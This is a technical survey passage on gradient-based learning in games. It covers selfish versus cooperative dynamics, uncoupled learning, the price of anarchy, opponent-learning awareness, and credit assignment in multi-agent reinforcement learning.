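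Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, in which entries mirrored across the diagonal have opposite signs. If the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game and selfish players climb its potential. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, Letcher and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations that describe frictionless motion. As selfish players move in such a game, the length of the vector formed by their own slopes stays constant, as energy does in a frictionless system.

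Most games have both parts, but this splits the matrix, not the game. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) points out that the split depends on the choice of coordinates, and that a game cannot in general be written as the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game.

The antisymmetric part is also the basis for a correction that Letcher and colleagues propose to stop the circling. In the example, the correction adds −λx to player 1's movement and −λy to player 2's, with λ > 0, so the distance from the origin shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). But to compute it, a player needs to know how the other player's slope changes when it changes its own strategy, so it no longer uses only its own payoff.

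### Two players with two actions

Singh and colleagues worked out what selfish gradient ascent does in every game with two players and two actions each. If p and q are the probabilities of each player's first action, each own slope depends only on the other player's probability, and does so linearly:

dp/dt = k₁q − m₁ and dq/dt = k₂p − m₂.

Here k₁ is the sum of player 1's payoffs when both players choose their first action and when both choose their second, minus the sum of its payoffs in the other two outcomes. m₁ is how much more player 1 gets from its second action than from its first when player 2 chooses its second. Player 2's constants have the same form.

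The Jacobian has zeros on the diagonal, and its eigenvalues are ±√(k₁k₂). If neither k₁ nor k₂ is zero, both slopes are zero at only one point, the centre (m₂/k₂, m₁/k₁), which may lie outside the unit square.

If k₁k₂ is positive, the eigenvalues are real with opposite signs, so the centre is a saddle. The players end on the boundary, usually at a corner, unless they start on the line that leads into the centre. If k₁ or k₂ is zero, at least one player has a constant slope. If that slope isn't zero, the player moves to 0 or 1, after which the other player's slope is constant too. In these cases, any point where the players stop is a Nash equilibrium.

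The players can circle endlessly only if k₁k₂ is negative and the centre lies inside the square. Suppose a worker either works or shirks, and an employer either inspects or trusts. In each pair of payoffs, the worker's comes first.

| | Employer inspects | Employer trusts |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker works** | 3, 1 | 3, 2 |
| **Worker shirks** | 0, −1 | 4, −4 |

With p as the probability of working and q as the probability of inspecting, the selfish rule is

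dp/dt = 4q − 1 and dq/dt = 3 − 4p.

The worker works more when inspections are frequent, the employer then inspects less, the worker begins to shirk, and the employer inspects more again. The players circle the point (3/4, 1/4), which is the only Nash equilibrium. The largest circle that fits in the square has a radius of 1/4. Players who start outside this circle hit the edge of the square and eventually join the circle. From (1, 1), for example, q falls along the edge p = 1 until q = 1/4, and the players then follow the circle.

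The average payoffs converge even though the strategies keep circling. Over one full circle, p returns to its starting value, so 4q − 1 averages zero and q averages 1/4. For the same reason, p averages 3/4. The square of p − 3/4 also returns to its starting value, and it changes at the rate 8(p − 3/4)(q − 1/4), so this product averages zero. Each payoff is a linear combination of a constant, p, q and pq, so its average equals its value at the centre.

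Singh and colleagues prove that in games of this size, either the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or the average payoffs converge to those of an equilibrium. The result also holds for finite steps that shrink at a suitable rate.

In the inspection game, the worker's payoff averages 3 and the employer's averages 0.5, although on the largest circle the employer's payoff swings between about −0.77 and 1.77. Cooperative players ascend W = 5p − q, so from every start they reach the profile where the worker always works and the employer always trusts. The worker still gets 3 there, but the employer gets 2. So the theorem guarantees selfish players the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be inefficient.

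### Climbing the wrong function

Selfish players in the prisoner's dilemma don't circle. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the centre lies at (−1, −1), well outside the square. The Jacobian has −1 in both off-diagonal positions, so it is symmetric and the players climb the potential given earlier, with p and q again the probabilities of cooperating:

P = −(p + q + pq).

| Outcome | P | W |
|---|---|---|
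| Both cooperate | −3 | 6 |
| Only one cooperates | −1 | 5 |
| Both defect | 0 | 2 |

P ranks these outcomes in the opposite order to W because it includes a player's gain from switching but not the harm to the other player. For example, when one of two cooperators defects, P rises by 2, the amount that player gains, even though the other player loses 3.

In any game, total welfare changes along a selfish path at the rate

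dW/dt = the sum over all players of [(own slope)² + (own slope) × (external effect)].

The squared terms are never negative, so W can fall only if the harm players' moves do to others outweighs what the movers gain. In this prisoner's dilemma, the harm is larger than the gain at every profile, so W falls until play reaches mutual defection.

### Two users of a shared resource

The loss is smaller in the shared-resource game, where player i uses xᵢ, total use is X, and the payoff is xᵢ(1 − X). Cooperative players stop at any split of X = 1/2. A selfish player's slope is

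∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ = 1 − X − xᵢ.

The term 1 − X is the value of an extra unit to the player who uses it, and −xᵢ is the value lost on the units that player already uses. The player ignores the value lost on everyone else's units. With two players, both slopes are zero when each uses 1/3. Each then gets 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, compared with 1/8 if each used 1/4.

The Jacobian has rows (−2, −1) and (−1, −2), with eigenvalues −1 and −3. A gap between the players shrinks like e^(−t), and an error in total use shrinks like e^(−3t), so this inefficient profile is asymptotically stable. The Jacobian is also symmetric, and the potential

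P = x₁ + x₂ − x₁² − x₂² − x₁x₂

is concave, so every start leads to the same outcome.

Selfish play therefore removes the advantage of starting with a larger share. From (0.5, 0.2), cooperative players stop at (0.4, 0.1), with payoffs of 0.2 and 0.05, while selfish players end at (1/3, 1/3), with payoffs of 0.111 each. The total is lower under selfish play, but player 2 gets more than twice as much as it does when both cooperate.

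*A Whirlwind Tour of Game Theory* presents a version in which n users share bandwidth. At the Nash equilibrium, each uses 1/(n + 1) of the bandwidth and gets a payoff of 1/(n + 1)², so the total payoff is n/(n + 1)². The best possible total is 1/4 for any number of users. With ten users, the equilibrium total is about 0.083, a third of the best, and with a hundred it is less than 0.01. As the group grows, each user bears a smaller share of the harm from its own use.

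### Equilibria that no uncoupled rule can guarantee

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that circling results from what the players know, rather than from a defect specific to gradient ascent. In an uncoupled rule, a player's movement can depend on its own payoff function and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoff functions. The paper proves that no uncoupled rule converges to the Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. The theorem covers smooth rules in continuous time for which all the eigenvalues of the dynamics at the equilibrium have negative real parts.

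One of their proofs uses a game introduced by James Jordan, in which three players each choose between two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player gets 1 for differing and 0 for matching. In the only Nash equilibrium, every player chooses each action half the time.

A slight change to the other players' payoffs can move the equilibrium. Each player mixes so as to keep another player indifferent, so player 1's equilibrium probability depends on player 3's payoffs and not on player 1's own. For any probability y close to 1/2, some nearby game therefore has the same payoffs for player 1 but its equilibrium at (y, 1/2, 1/2). *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026), which builds on this construction, describes the other players' parameters as invisible to player 1's rule.

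Player 1 must stand still at the equilibrium of each of these games. Since its rule gives the same movement in all of them, it must stand still at (y, 1/2, 1/2) for every such y, including in Jordan's original game. Small changes in its own strategy therefore don't affect its movement there, so the first diagonal entry of the Jacobian of the dynamics is zero. The other two diagonal entries are zero by the same argument. The eigenvalues then sum to zero and can't all have negative real parts, which contradicts the assumption that the equilibrium was stable.

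Selfish gradient ascent is one such rule. In Jordan's game, its Jacobian at the equilibrium has eigenvalues of −2 and about 1 ± 1.7i, so players who start near the equilibrium with slightly different strategies spiral away from it. They end in a cycle that gives each of them an average payoff of about 0.66, compared with 0.5 at the equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't rule out success in narrower classes of games. Hart and Mas-Colell list two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games and games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies. In the first two classes, a player can infer enough about the other's payoffs from its own. For a class that includes two-player zero-sum games, *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) gives an uncoupled rule whose strategies themselves approach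 equilibrium, even if players see only the payoffs they receive. The error after T rounds shrinks roughly like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

Players can also find an equilibrium by experimenting at random and remembering past play, which is closer to a search than to gradient ascent. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that such players need to remember only the last two rounds to find a pure Nash equilibrium, where nobody randomises, whenever one exists.

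The theorem does not apply to rules that use everyone's payoffs. For example, players who know the whole game could compute its equilibrium and move straight towards it. The theorem also does not cover cooperative gradient dynamics, because the external effect depends on the other players' payoffs.

### Why strict equilibria attract learners

With finitely many actions, the equilibria that common learning rules reliably reach are the strict ones, where each player has a single best reply. These equilibria are always corners, meaning that each player uses one action with certainty. That action is better than the alternatives by a clear margin, so it remains best after a small disturbance and the players return to the equilibrium.

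At a mixed equilibrium, each player is indifferent between the actions it uses, so there is no such margin. The zeros on the Jacobian's diagonal again rule out asymptotic stability under gradient ascent.

*No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proves the same for a much larger family of rules, called follow the regularized leader. Each player scores every action by the total payoff it would have earned so far. The player then chooses the strategy with the highest expected score minus a penalty that discourages committing to one action too early. A quadratic penalty gives a close relative of projected gradient ascent, and an entropy penalty gives the replicator equation.

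The proof follows a region of possible starting scores. An action's score grows at a rate that depends on what the other players do, not on the player's own scores, so the region can change shape but keeps the same volume. If a mixed equilibrium inside the strategy set were asymptotically stable, the region would have to shrink towards it, which the constant volume rules out. This conflict doesn't arise at a corner, where a vast range of scores leads to the same choice. Once an action is far enough ahead, increasing its lead makes little or no difference to the strategy.

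*Survival of the strictest* (2021) shows that mixed equilibria remain unstable when players have only noisy, partial information, whatever schedule of step sizes they use. Players who don't settle at a single point may still settle into a set of actions. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) proves that such a set is attracting exactly when any player who deviates from it unilaterally loses by doing so. Mutual defection is such a set in the prisoner's dilemma, while in the inspection game only the full set of actions qualifies.

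When strategies are continuous, players are no longer sure to reach an equilibrium just because it is strict. Hart and Mas-Colell give a second proof of their theorem in which players fail to reach a strict equilibrium.

A strict equilibrium need not be efficient, because strictness means only that any player who deviated alone would lose by it. So and Ma note that learning can stabilise at strict equilibria that are bad for everyone, but they find a closer link between stability and efficiency at mixed equilibria.

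### The price of anarchy

The usual measure of what selfishness costs is the price of anarchy. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, proposed comparing the worst Nash equilibrium with the best outcome for the group, in order to measure what a network loses when nobody coordinates its traffic. For payoffs, one can define the ratio as

price of anarchy = highest possible total / total at the worst Nash equilibrium,

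so that 1 means no loss. For costs, the fraction is the other way up. The prisoner's dilemma above has a price of anarchy of 6/2 = 3, and the shared-resource game with two users has one of (1/4)/(2/9) = 1.125.

*Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007) illustrates the measure with an example from Arthur Pigou. Many drivers choose between two roads. One always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so selfish drivers all take it and spend an hour each. If half took each road, the average would be 45 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. This is also the upper limit for road networks of any size in which travel times rise linearly with traffic. Without the restriction to linear travel times, there is no upper limit.

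The ratio depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma changes no one's behaviour but lowers the game's price of anarchy from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.18. This matters less for travel times, which have a natural zero.

It also describes equilibria, not the learning that might lead to them. Roughgarden and Tardos point out that a bound on the loss means more if we can expect players to reach an equilibrium. In the common-interest game with payoffs of 3 and 1 for matching, counting the mixed equilibrium at (1/4, 1/4) raises the ratio from 3 to 4, although gradient learners almost never end there. In Jordan's game, the equilibrium gives a ratio of 2/1.5, or 1.33, while the selfish cycle comes within 1% of the best total.

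## Can players who seek only their own payoff still reach a Pareto-optimal outcome?

Selfish players do well in Jordan's game even though their strategies never settle. In other games they can end at a Pareto-optimal profile, or very close to one. Whether they do depends on the game, how they interpret changes in their payoffs, and who the other players are.

### Mixed equilibria that selfish players stay near

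So and Ma study Nash equilibria in which every player plays all of its actions with positive probability. Such an equilibrium can't be asymptotically stable under gradient ascent, so they look for a weaker form of stability, in which small disturbances neither grow nor die out.

Because players don't know how the others learn, So and Ma want this to hold for many selfish rules at once. Any small move that raises a player's own payoff can be written as the player's gradient multiplied by a positive-definite matrix (a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive). Allowing each player any such matrix, So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable if the eigenvalues of the resulting Jacobian are purely imaginary for every choice of matrices.

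With two players and two actions each, the matrices reduce to two positive speeds, s₁ and s₂, and the eigenvalues are ±√(s₁s₂k₁k₂), with k₁ and k₂ as in Singh and colleagues' analysis. In the inspection game, k₁k₂ is negative, so the equilibrium at (3/4, 1/4) is uniformly stable. In the common-interest game that pays 3 or 1 for matching, k₁k₂ is positive and players leave the mixed equilibrium at (1/4, 1/4). Leaving makes them better off, because each gets 0.75 there and at least 1 at either corner where they match.

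So and Ma show that this link between stability and efficiency is general, but they leave out part of each player's payoff. At an equilibrium x*, the strategic part of player i's payoff is what it gains by departing from its own equilibrium strategy, given what the others are doing:

uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(x with player i back at xᵢ*).

The rest of the payoff depends only on the other players, and a selfish rule never responds to it. Two games are strategically equivalent if they differ only in that remainder, and selfish learners behave identically in both. An equilibrium is strategically Pareto-optimal if no profile makes every player's strategic part positive. The main result is a chain of implications:

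uniformly stable at every profile nearby ⟹ strategically Pareto-optimal ⟹ uniformly stable at the equilibrium itself.

The chain requires pairs of players to influence each other's incentives, and these two-way links must connect the whole group. Jordan's game doesn't qualify, since player 1 responds to player 2 but player 2 responds only to player 3. If all payoffs are sums of terms that each involve only two players, the three properties coincide.

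In the inspection game, the worker's strategic part is 4(p − 3/4)(q − 1/4) and the employer's is the same expression with a minus sign. The two can never both be positive, so the equilibrium is strategically Pareto-optimal. So and Ma prove that every case covered by the first implication has this form. Near such an equilibrium, each pair of players must have exactly opposed incentives, once the payoffs are in suitable units. If three players' payoffs also contained a term in which all three strategies interact, the coefficients of that term would have to sum to zero for every pair of players, which is possible only if all three are zero. The players' incentives are therefore those of a set of two-player contests in which one player gains what the other loses. So and Ma compare their result to Adam Smith's invisible hand, but the result applies to a narrow class of games.

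### Why this doesn't rescue the prisoner's dilemma

A strategically Pareto-optimal equilibrium can still leave every player worse off than another outcome would. At the equilibrium of the inspection game, the worker gets 3 and the employer gets 0.5. If the worker worked 90% of the time and the employer never inspected, the worker would get 3.1 and the employer 1.4. The worker would gain because the employer inspects less, and the employer would gain because the worker works more. Both gains are external effects, which the strategic parts leave out.

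In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, player 1's payoff is

u₁ = (1 + 4q) − p(1 + q).

The first bracket depends only on player 2. Removing it and the corresponding bracket in player 2's payoff leaves payoffs of −p(1 + q) and −q(1 + p), which make mutual defection the best outcome for both players. Selfish learners can't distinguish this game from the prisoner's dilemma, because the slope of each player's payoff with respect to their own strategy is the same in both. Mutual defection is also a strict equilibrium at a corner, while the theorem concerns mixed equilibria.

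So and Ma extend the theory to equilibria in which players leave some actions unused, provided that every unused action is strictly worse than the ones in use. Players can then ignore the unused actions, and the results apply to the smaller game that remains.

So and Ma also give a rule for reaching the equilibria in their theorem. Each player computes a smoothed best response, the strategy that maximises its own payoff minus β times a penalty for lopsided strategies, and moves a fraction η of the way there. If the equilibrium and its neighbourhood are uniformly stable, and η is at most a constant times β², players settle close to the equilibrium from every start. A smaller β brings them closer but requires smaller steps. In the inspection game with an entropy penalty and β = 0.1, the resting point is about (0.774, 0.281) and is stable for η below about 0.035. With β = 0.05, it is about (0.763,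 0.265), but η must be below about 0.009. Overall, the error after T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/2), so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. If an equilibrium isn't uniformly stable, then for some penalties no step size makes the nearby resting point stable once β is small.

They leave open whether selfish players can move away from an inefficient equilibrium in a way that benefits all of them at first. Players who avoid a bad equilibrium don't necessarily reach a better outcome.

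### Taking credit for the other player's moves

Selfish players can escape mutual defection even in the one-shot game if they mistake the cause of their gains. In *Stubborn learning*, Laslier and Walliser (2011) study players who raise or lower their strategies by a small fixed step each period. A player continues in the same direction if their payoff rose, reverses direction if it fell, and picks a direction at random if it didn't change. Players can follow this rule without knowing the game or the other player's payoff.

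A gradient player considers how its own move would change its payoff if the other player did not move, whereas a stubborn player responds to the combined effect of both moves as if its own move had caused all of it. Suppose two stubborn players in the prisoner's dilemma both start with a one-half probability of cooperating, and player 1 begins by cooperating more while player 2 cooperates less. Player 1's payoff falls, so it reverses direction, while player 2's payoff rises, so it continues. Both are now cooperating less and both payoffs fall, so both players reverse direction. From then on, they cooperate more at every step and both payoffs keep rising.

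Both players increase their cooperation at the same rate, so any initial gap between them remains until one cooperates fully. From p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, they reach about (1, 0.8). Player 1 can't cooperate any more, so player 2 would only lose payoff by raising q further. The players then move back and forth within a couple of steps of this point, with payoffs of about 2.4 and 3.4.

Laslier and Walliser prove a general version for symmetric games with two actions per player. If W has a single peak, and both players play the same strategy at that peak, then players who start inside the square move towards it. They reach the peak if it is also a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, they stop close to where they first hit the boundary.

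In this prisoner's dilemma, every such stopping point lies next to a Pareto-optimal profile. All profiles with p = 1 maximise the weighted sum 2u₁ + 3u₂, and all profiles with q = 1 maximise 3u₁ + 2u₂. But the payoffs can be very uneven. From (0.9, 0.1), the players stop near (1, 0.2), where player 1 gets 0.6, less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

Stubborn players can end with more equal payoffs than cooperative ones. When the lone defector's payoff is 7, stubborn players stop where p + q = 5/3, because both payoffs begin to fall beyond that line. Starting from (p, q) = (0.6, 0.4), they settle around (0.933, 0.733), which is Pareto-optimal and gives them about 2.4 and 3.8. Cooperative players starting from the same point end with 0 and 7.

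The rule works here partly because both players take steps of the same size. If player 2's steps were less than about 43% as long as player 1's, then at (1/2, 1/2) in the original prisoner's dilemma, player 1's payoff would fall whenever both cooperated more. Player 1 would lose more from its own extra cooperation than it gained from player 2's, so it would reverse direction and cooperate less.

The rule has no such advantage in other games. In common-interest games, stubborn players reach a pure Nash equilibrium, but if there are two, which one they reach depends on the initial conditions. In zero-sum games without a pure equilibrium, such as matching pennies, their strategies circle the mixed equilibrium in a square that slowly grows until it reaches the boundary.

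### Assuming that the other player keeps its payoff

A player can also be wrong about how the other will react. Heifetz and Peña (2025), in *Nash equilibria are extremely unstable in most games*, study players who each assume that the other will adjust its strategy to keep its payoff constant. They compare this to taxi drivers who stop work once they have earned their usual daily income. With j as the other player, the resulting "utility-taking" rule is

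dxᵢ/dt = ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ − (∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ) · (∂uⱼ/∂xᵢ)/(∂uⱼ/∂xⱼ).

The fraction at the end, with a minus sign, is how much player j would have to change its strategy for each unit of change in xᵢ. Player i must know the slopes of player j's payoff to compute it, so the rule isn't uncoupled. Player i still seeks only its own payoff, though.

In their main example, each player's payoff is

uᵢ = xᵢ(1 + xⱼ/4) − xᵢ²/2.

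Standard selfish players reach the only Nash equilibrium, (4/3, 4/3), from every starting point and get 0.89 each. They would get 1 each at (2, 2), which cooperative players reach from every starting point because W is concave.

If both utility-taking players start at 1.5, they also reach (2, 2). Each starts above its best reply, so raising its strategy further lowers its own payoff. Player 1 expects that if it raises x₁, player 2 will benefit and then cancel that benefit by raising x₂, which helps player 1. Player 2 reasons the same way, so both move up. If both start at 1.2, below their best replies, each expects the other to cancel a benefit by lowering its strategy. Both move down and stop at (1, 1), where each gets a payoff of 0.75, less than at the Nash equilibrium.

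The rule stops wherever the two players' indifference curves are tangent. They are tangent at interior Pareto-optimal profiles, but also at (1, 1), where both players would gain by increasing their actions together.

At a Nash equilibrium away from the boundary, ∂uⱼ/∂xⱼ is zero, so the rule divides by zero. Heifetz and Peña prove that in almost all smooth two-player games (an open and dense set), the rule is undefined at Nash equilibria and its speed tends to infinity nearby. When both players are at 1.34 in the example, each moves at a speed of about 22, compared with 0.005 under the standard rule. Many paths that start away from the diagonal reach one of the best-reply lines at unbounded speed, and the rule doesn't define what happens next. So the assumption leads to efficiency from some starting points but can't fully describe how players behave.

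### Slow learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

When the same players play a game repeatedly, cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, because each player can make its cooperation depend on the others' past actions. Selfish learners then need to find a good equilibrium among many. Wolfe and Plotkin study this problem with large populations in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*.

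In their model, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other b. Wolfe and Plotkin call a player's probability of cooperating after the other cooperated its reciprocity, and the probability after a defection its forgiveness. Let r be the other player's reciprocity minus its forgiveness. In the long run,

the other's rate of cooperation = its forgiveness + r × (one's own rate of cooperation).

One more unit of cooperation therefore lowers a player's payoff by c and raises it by br, so cooperating more increases the payoff only if r is greater than c/b. If the other player always cooperates or always defects, r is zero and cooperating more never helps. A player who uses tit-for-tat copies the other's last move, which makes r equal to 1, so cooperating more with them always increases the payoff.

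Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players with b = 1 and c = 1/2, so the threshold was r = 1/2. Everyone played everyone else, and then all players simultaneously adjusted their strategies along the gradient of their own average payoff. Players started with random strategies, and every probability stayed between 0.001 and 0.999. The two main simulations differed only in the players' learning rates (step sizes).

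| | Everyone learns at rate 0.2 | Rates spread from 0.01 to 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Constant defection | Close to generous tit-for-tat |
| Payoff per round at that strategy | 0.0005 | 0.499 |
| Recovery from 500 random disturbances | Never | Always |

A player using generous tit-for-tat almost always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates about half the time after a defection. Its r is exactly c/b, so the other player gets 0.499 with any strategy. When both players use generous tit-for-tat, neither can gain by deviating, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. It isn't quite Pareto-optimal, because players who always tried to cooperate would get 0.4995 each.

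Against the random initial population, every player's gradient points towards less reciprocity and less forgiveness. Fast learners soon lose most of both. Slow learners barely change at first, and by the time they do, most of the others are defecting. Against constant defectors, a player's reciprocity hardly matters, because it rarely has any cooperation to reciprocate, and its forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as its reciprocity. The slow learners therefore become unforgiving but still reciprocate. Once enough reciprocal players remain, cooperating with them earns more than defecting, and the fast learners return to cooperating.

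Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by changing the learning rates when everyone's forgiveness had reached its minimum. A population whose players had learned at different rates until then still reached generous tit-for-tat when they all switched to the same low rate. A population whose players had all learned at the same rate still ended in defection when they switched to different rates. So the distribution of reciprocity at that moment had largely determined the outcome.

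The recovery from defection is a simulation result. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that an unforgiving population must end in constant defection under a certain condition, which the uniform population meets by step 1,900. They also prove a condition for reaching tit-for-tat, but it applies only if forgiveness stays at its minimum. The population with different learning rates becomes more forgiving before it meets that condition, so the proof doesn't cover its recovery.

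By a second theorem, if all players have maximum reciprocity, generous tit-for-tat is the only distribution at which every player's slope in forgiveness is zero. It still isn't locally stable, because disturbing a single player can start a move away from it. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that uniform learners cannot return if they all move to the same strategy with r below c/b and the learning rate is low enough, as it is at 0.2.

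For less orderly disturbances, they used simulations with 250 players. In each of 500 runs for each kind of population, they moved a random share of the players a random distance of up to 0.01 from generous tit-for-tat. No player returned to maximum reciprocity in any run when the players had a common rate, but all of them did in every run when their rates differed.

After 25,000 steps of the main simulation, one player was still exploiting the others' forgiveness. Wolfe and Plotkin continued with a weighted sample of 125 players and much larger steps. After ten billion updates, the sample was very close to generous tit-for-tat but had not reached it.

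Populations with a common learning rate also ended near generous tit-for-tat when Wolfe and Plotkin added small random errors to each update. But 98.9% of isolated pairs that learned with such errors fell below 5% cooperation. The benefit b must also be large enough compared with the cost c, and some ratios of b to c led to defection however much the learning rates varied. With ten players, the outcome often depended on the random start, while with 1,000 it was nearly always the same for given parameters.

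### A new partner every time

Players can also reach efficient outcomes by changing partners. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021), each player's cooperation depends on both players' previous moves. Pairs play a repeated game averaging 10,000 rounds, and then each player takes one small step along its own payoff gradient.

With 1,000 players and payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, fixed pairs ended with an average payoff close to 1, the payoff for mutual defection, though a few pairs reached full cooperation. When players drew new partners from the whole population after every step, the average payoff fell at first and then rose to 3, the highest possible average. This happened even when players didn't compute gradients, but tried a nearby strategy and kept it if it did better against their current partner.

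The players can also do better than they would by always cooperating. In one game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 0, but when only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets −1. Two players who take turns defecting therefore average 4 each, and a well-mixed population reached this average. The players can take turns because they remember the last round.

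Wolfe and Plotkin's uniform learners also played the whole population, yet ended in defection. The main difference is that they averaged each update over all opponents, while McAvoy and colleagues' players responded to one random partner at a time. Random partners make each update noisy, which may help in the same way as the random errors in Wolfe and Plotkin's model. But the two models also use different sets of strategies, which could contribute to the different outcomes.

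McAvoy and colleagues found no simple minimum for the number of possible partners. Groups slightly larger than two may still fail, and they note that more partners don't improve the outcome in every game. But the number of learning steps each player needs stays finite as the population grows.

### Taking account of how others learn

The selfish players described so far in this section are short-sighted. A learning-aware player, like those in Shcherbinin and colleagues' stag hunt, also considers how its strategy will change what others learn. In the simplest version, player 1 climbs

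u₁(x₁, x₂ + α · ∂u₂/∂x₂),

its own payoff after player 2 has taken one selfish step of size α. This is the idea behind a method called learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, looking ahead to how player 2 will learn gives player 1 even more reason to defect. The slope of player 2's payoff with respect to its own probability of cooperating is −1 − p, where p is player 1's probability of cooperating, so player 2 reduces its cooperation faster when player 1 cooperates more. In the repeated game, player 1 can instead teach player 2 to cooperate by choosing a strategy that rewards cooperation.

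A learning-aware player may exploit a short-sighted one. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found that the learning-aware player learns extortion, a strategy that makes cooperating more the other player's best option but gives the extorter most of the benefit. When two extorters trained against each other, each taught the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated fully.

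Groups that contained both short-sighted and learning-aware players reached cooperation even when they began with constant defection, but groups of only learning-aware players kept defecting. Learning-aware players updated their strategies only after a long series of games, so in these groups no player could watch another learn and discover that its own strategy influenced that learning.

The same reasoning explains why LOLA players cooperate when they look a few steps ahead but get low payoffs when they look many steps ahead. Over a few steps, the opponent each player imagines stays close to the real one, which is also trying to extort. Over many steps, the imagined opponent moves so far from the real one that each player plans as if the other were easy to extort, and both try to extort each other.

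Meulemans and colleagues also developed a way to estimate the learning-aware gradient from experience, without access to the other player's strategy or learning rule. They tested it in a simulated game where two players harvest apples that grow faster if someone cleans a river. Learning-aware players trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more fairly and earned more than players trained with earlier methods that also use only experience.

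Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, divide the work up to 2025 into two kinds of method, neither of which they needed. Some methods directly compute the effect on the other player's next update, which requires an assumption about how that player learns. Others have a slow learner observe a fast one over many updates.

In one study, researchers trained neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, using ordinary reinforcement learning on each network's own payoff. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. The networks weren't told which they faced, so they had to work it out and adapt during the game. They therefore learned quickly within a game, while training changed them slowly across games. As a result, each network could be extorted and could also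 learn to extort. The networks reached cooperation under two different training methods.

Networks that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection, as did networks that played the full variety of opponents but were given the opponent's identity at the start of each game.

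## How can separate players follow a gradient that depends on everyone's payoffs?

Selfish players usually need favourable circumstances to reach an efficient outcome, such as a mix of fast and slow learners or a steady supply of new partners. Cooperative players instead need information about other players' payoffs, which they often can't see, because the gradient they follow depends partly on those payoffs.

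### What a player can't find out by trial

A player can estimate the slope of its own payoff by experimenting. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and suppose player 2 cooperates half the time. If player 1 raises its rate of cooperation from 50% to 60%, its average payoff falls by 0.15, so it can infer a slope of −1.5. Player 2's average payoff rises by 0.35. That rise is the external effect, but only player 2 sees it, and player 2 may not know what caused it.

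Wind farms have the same problem. A turbine that extracts less energy from the wind loses some output, but the turbines behind it gain. In *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, Marden, Young and Pao (2011) consider turbines that measure only their own power and don't know one another's settings. Engineers can't calculate each turbine's effect on the others either, because they don't understand the airflow between turbines well enough.

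### Paying everyone the total

The simplest solution is to add up everyone's measured payoffs and give each player the total as its reward, as Nakayama and colleagues did with their groups of three. Each player then experiments with its own strategy and watches how the total changes. The player doesn't need to know anything about the game or the other players' choices. Its estimates of the gradient are right on average, so the group follows the cooperative gradient. The group can still stop at a poor local peak, as can any group that follows this gradient.

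The drawback is that the total payoff is noisy, because it also changes when the other players experiment, and a player can't tell their influence from its own. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Suppose each of N players contributes either 1 or nothing to the total, with equal probability. The expected total has a slope of 1 with respect to each player's probability of contributing. A standard way to estimate this slope from a single round is to subtract the average total, N/2, from that round's total, then multiply the result by 2 if the player contributed or by −2 if it didn't. The estimate averages 1 for any N, but its variance is N − 1.

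| Players | Standard deviation of the estimate | Rounds that suggest contributing more | Rounds needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 11 | 3.2 | 62% | 1,000 |
| 101 | 10 | 54% | 10,000 |
| 1,001 | 31.6 | 51% | 100,000 |

A player on its own gets the exact slope from one round, but with 1,000 others, the estimate from one round is little better than a coin toss. The figures in the table also depend on players knowing the average total. If they used the raw total, the standard deviation with 101 players would be about 101 instead of 10.

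Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that this pattern is general. An agent that learns from the value of everyone's joint action has gradient estimates with more variance than one that learns from the average value of its own action. The extra variance grows at most linearly with the number of agents and quadratically with how much a single agent's choice can matter. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also traces the noise in an agent's gradient to the other agents' contributions.

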